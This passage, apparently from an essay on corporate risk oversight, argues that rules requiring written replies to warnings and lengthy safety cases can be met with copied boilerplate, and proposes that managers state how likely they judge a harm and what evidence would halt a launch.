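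Companies can satisfy nearly all of these rules without thinking about the risk. A manager can answer 400 warnings with the sentence "We have considered this risk and accept it", and a company can produce a 200-page safety case that nobody on the launch committee reads. The pharmacist would get her written reply but learn nothing from it. A better form would require the manager to state how likely she thinks the harm is and what evidence would make her stop the launch, because those answers are hard to copy from the previous reply.
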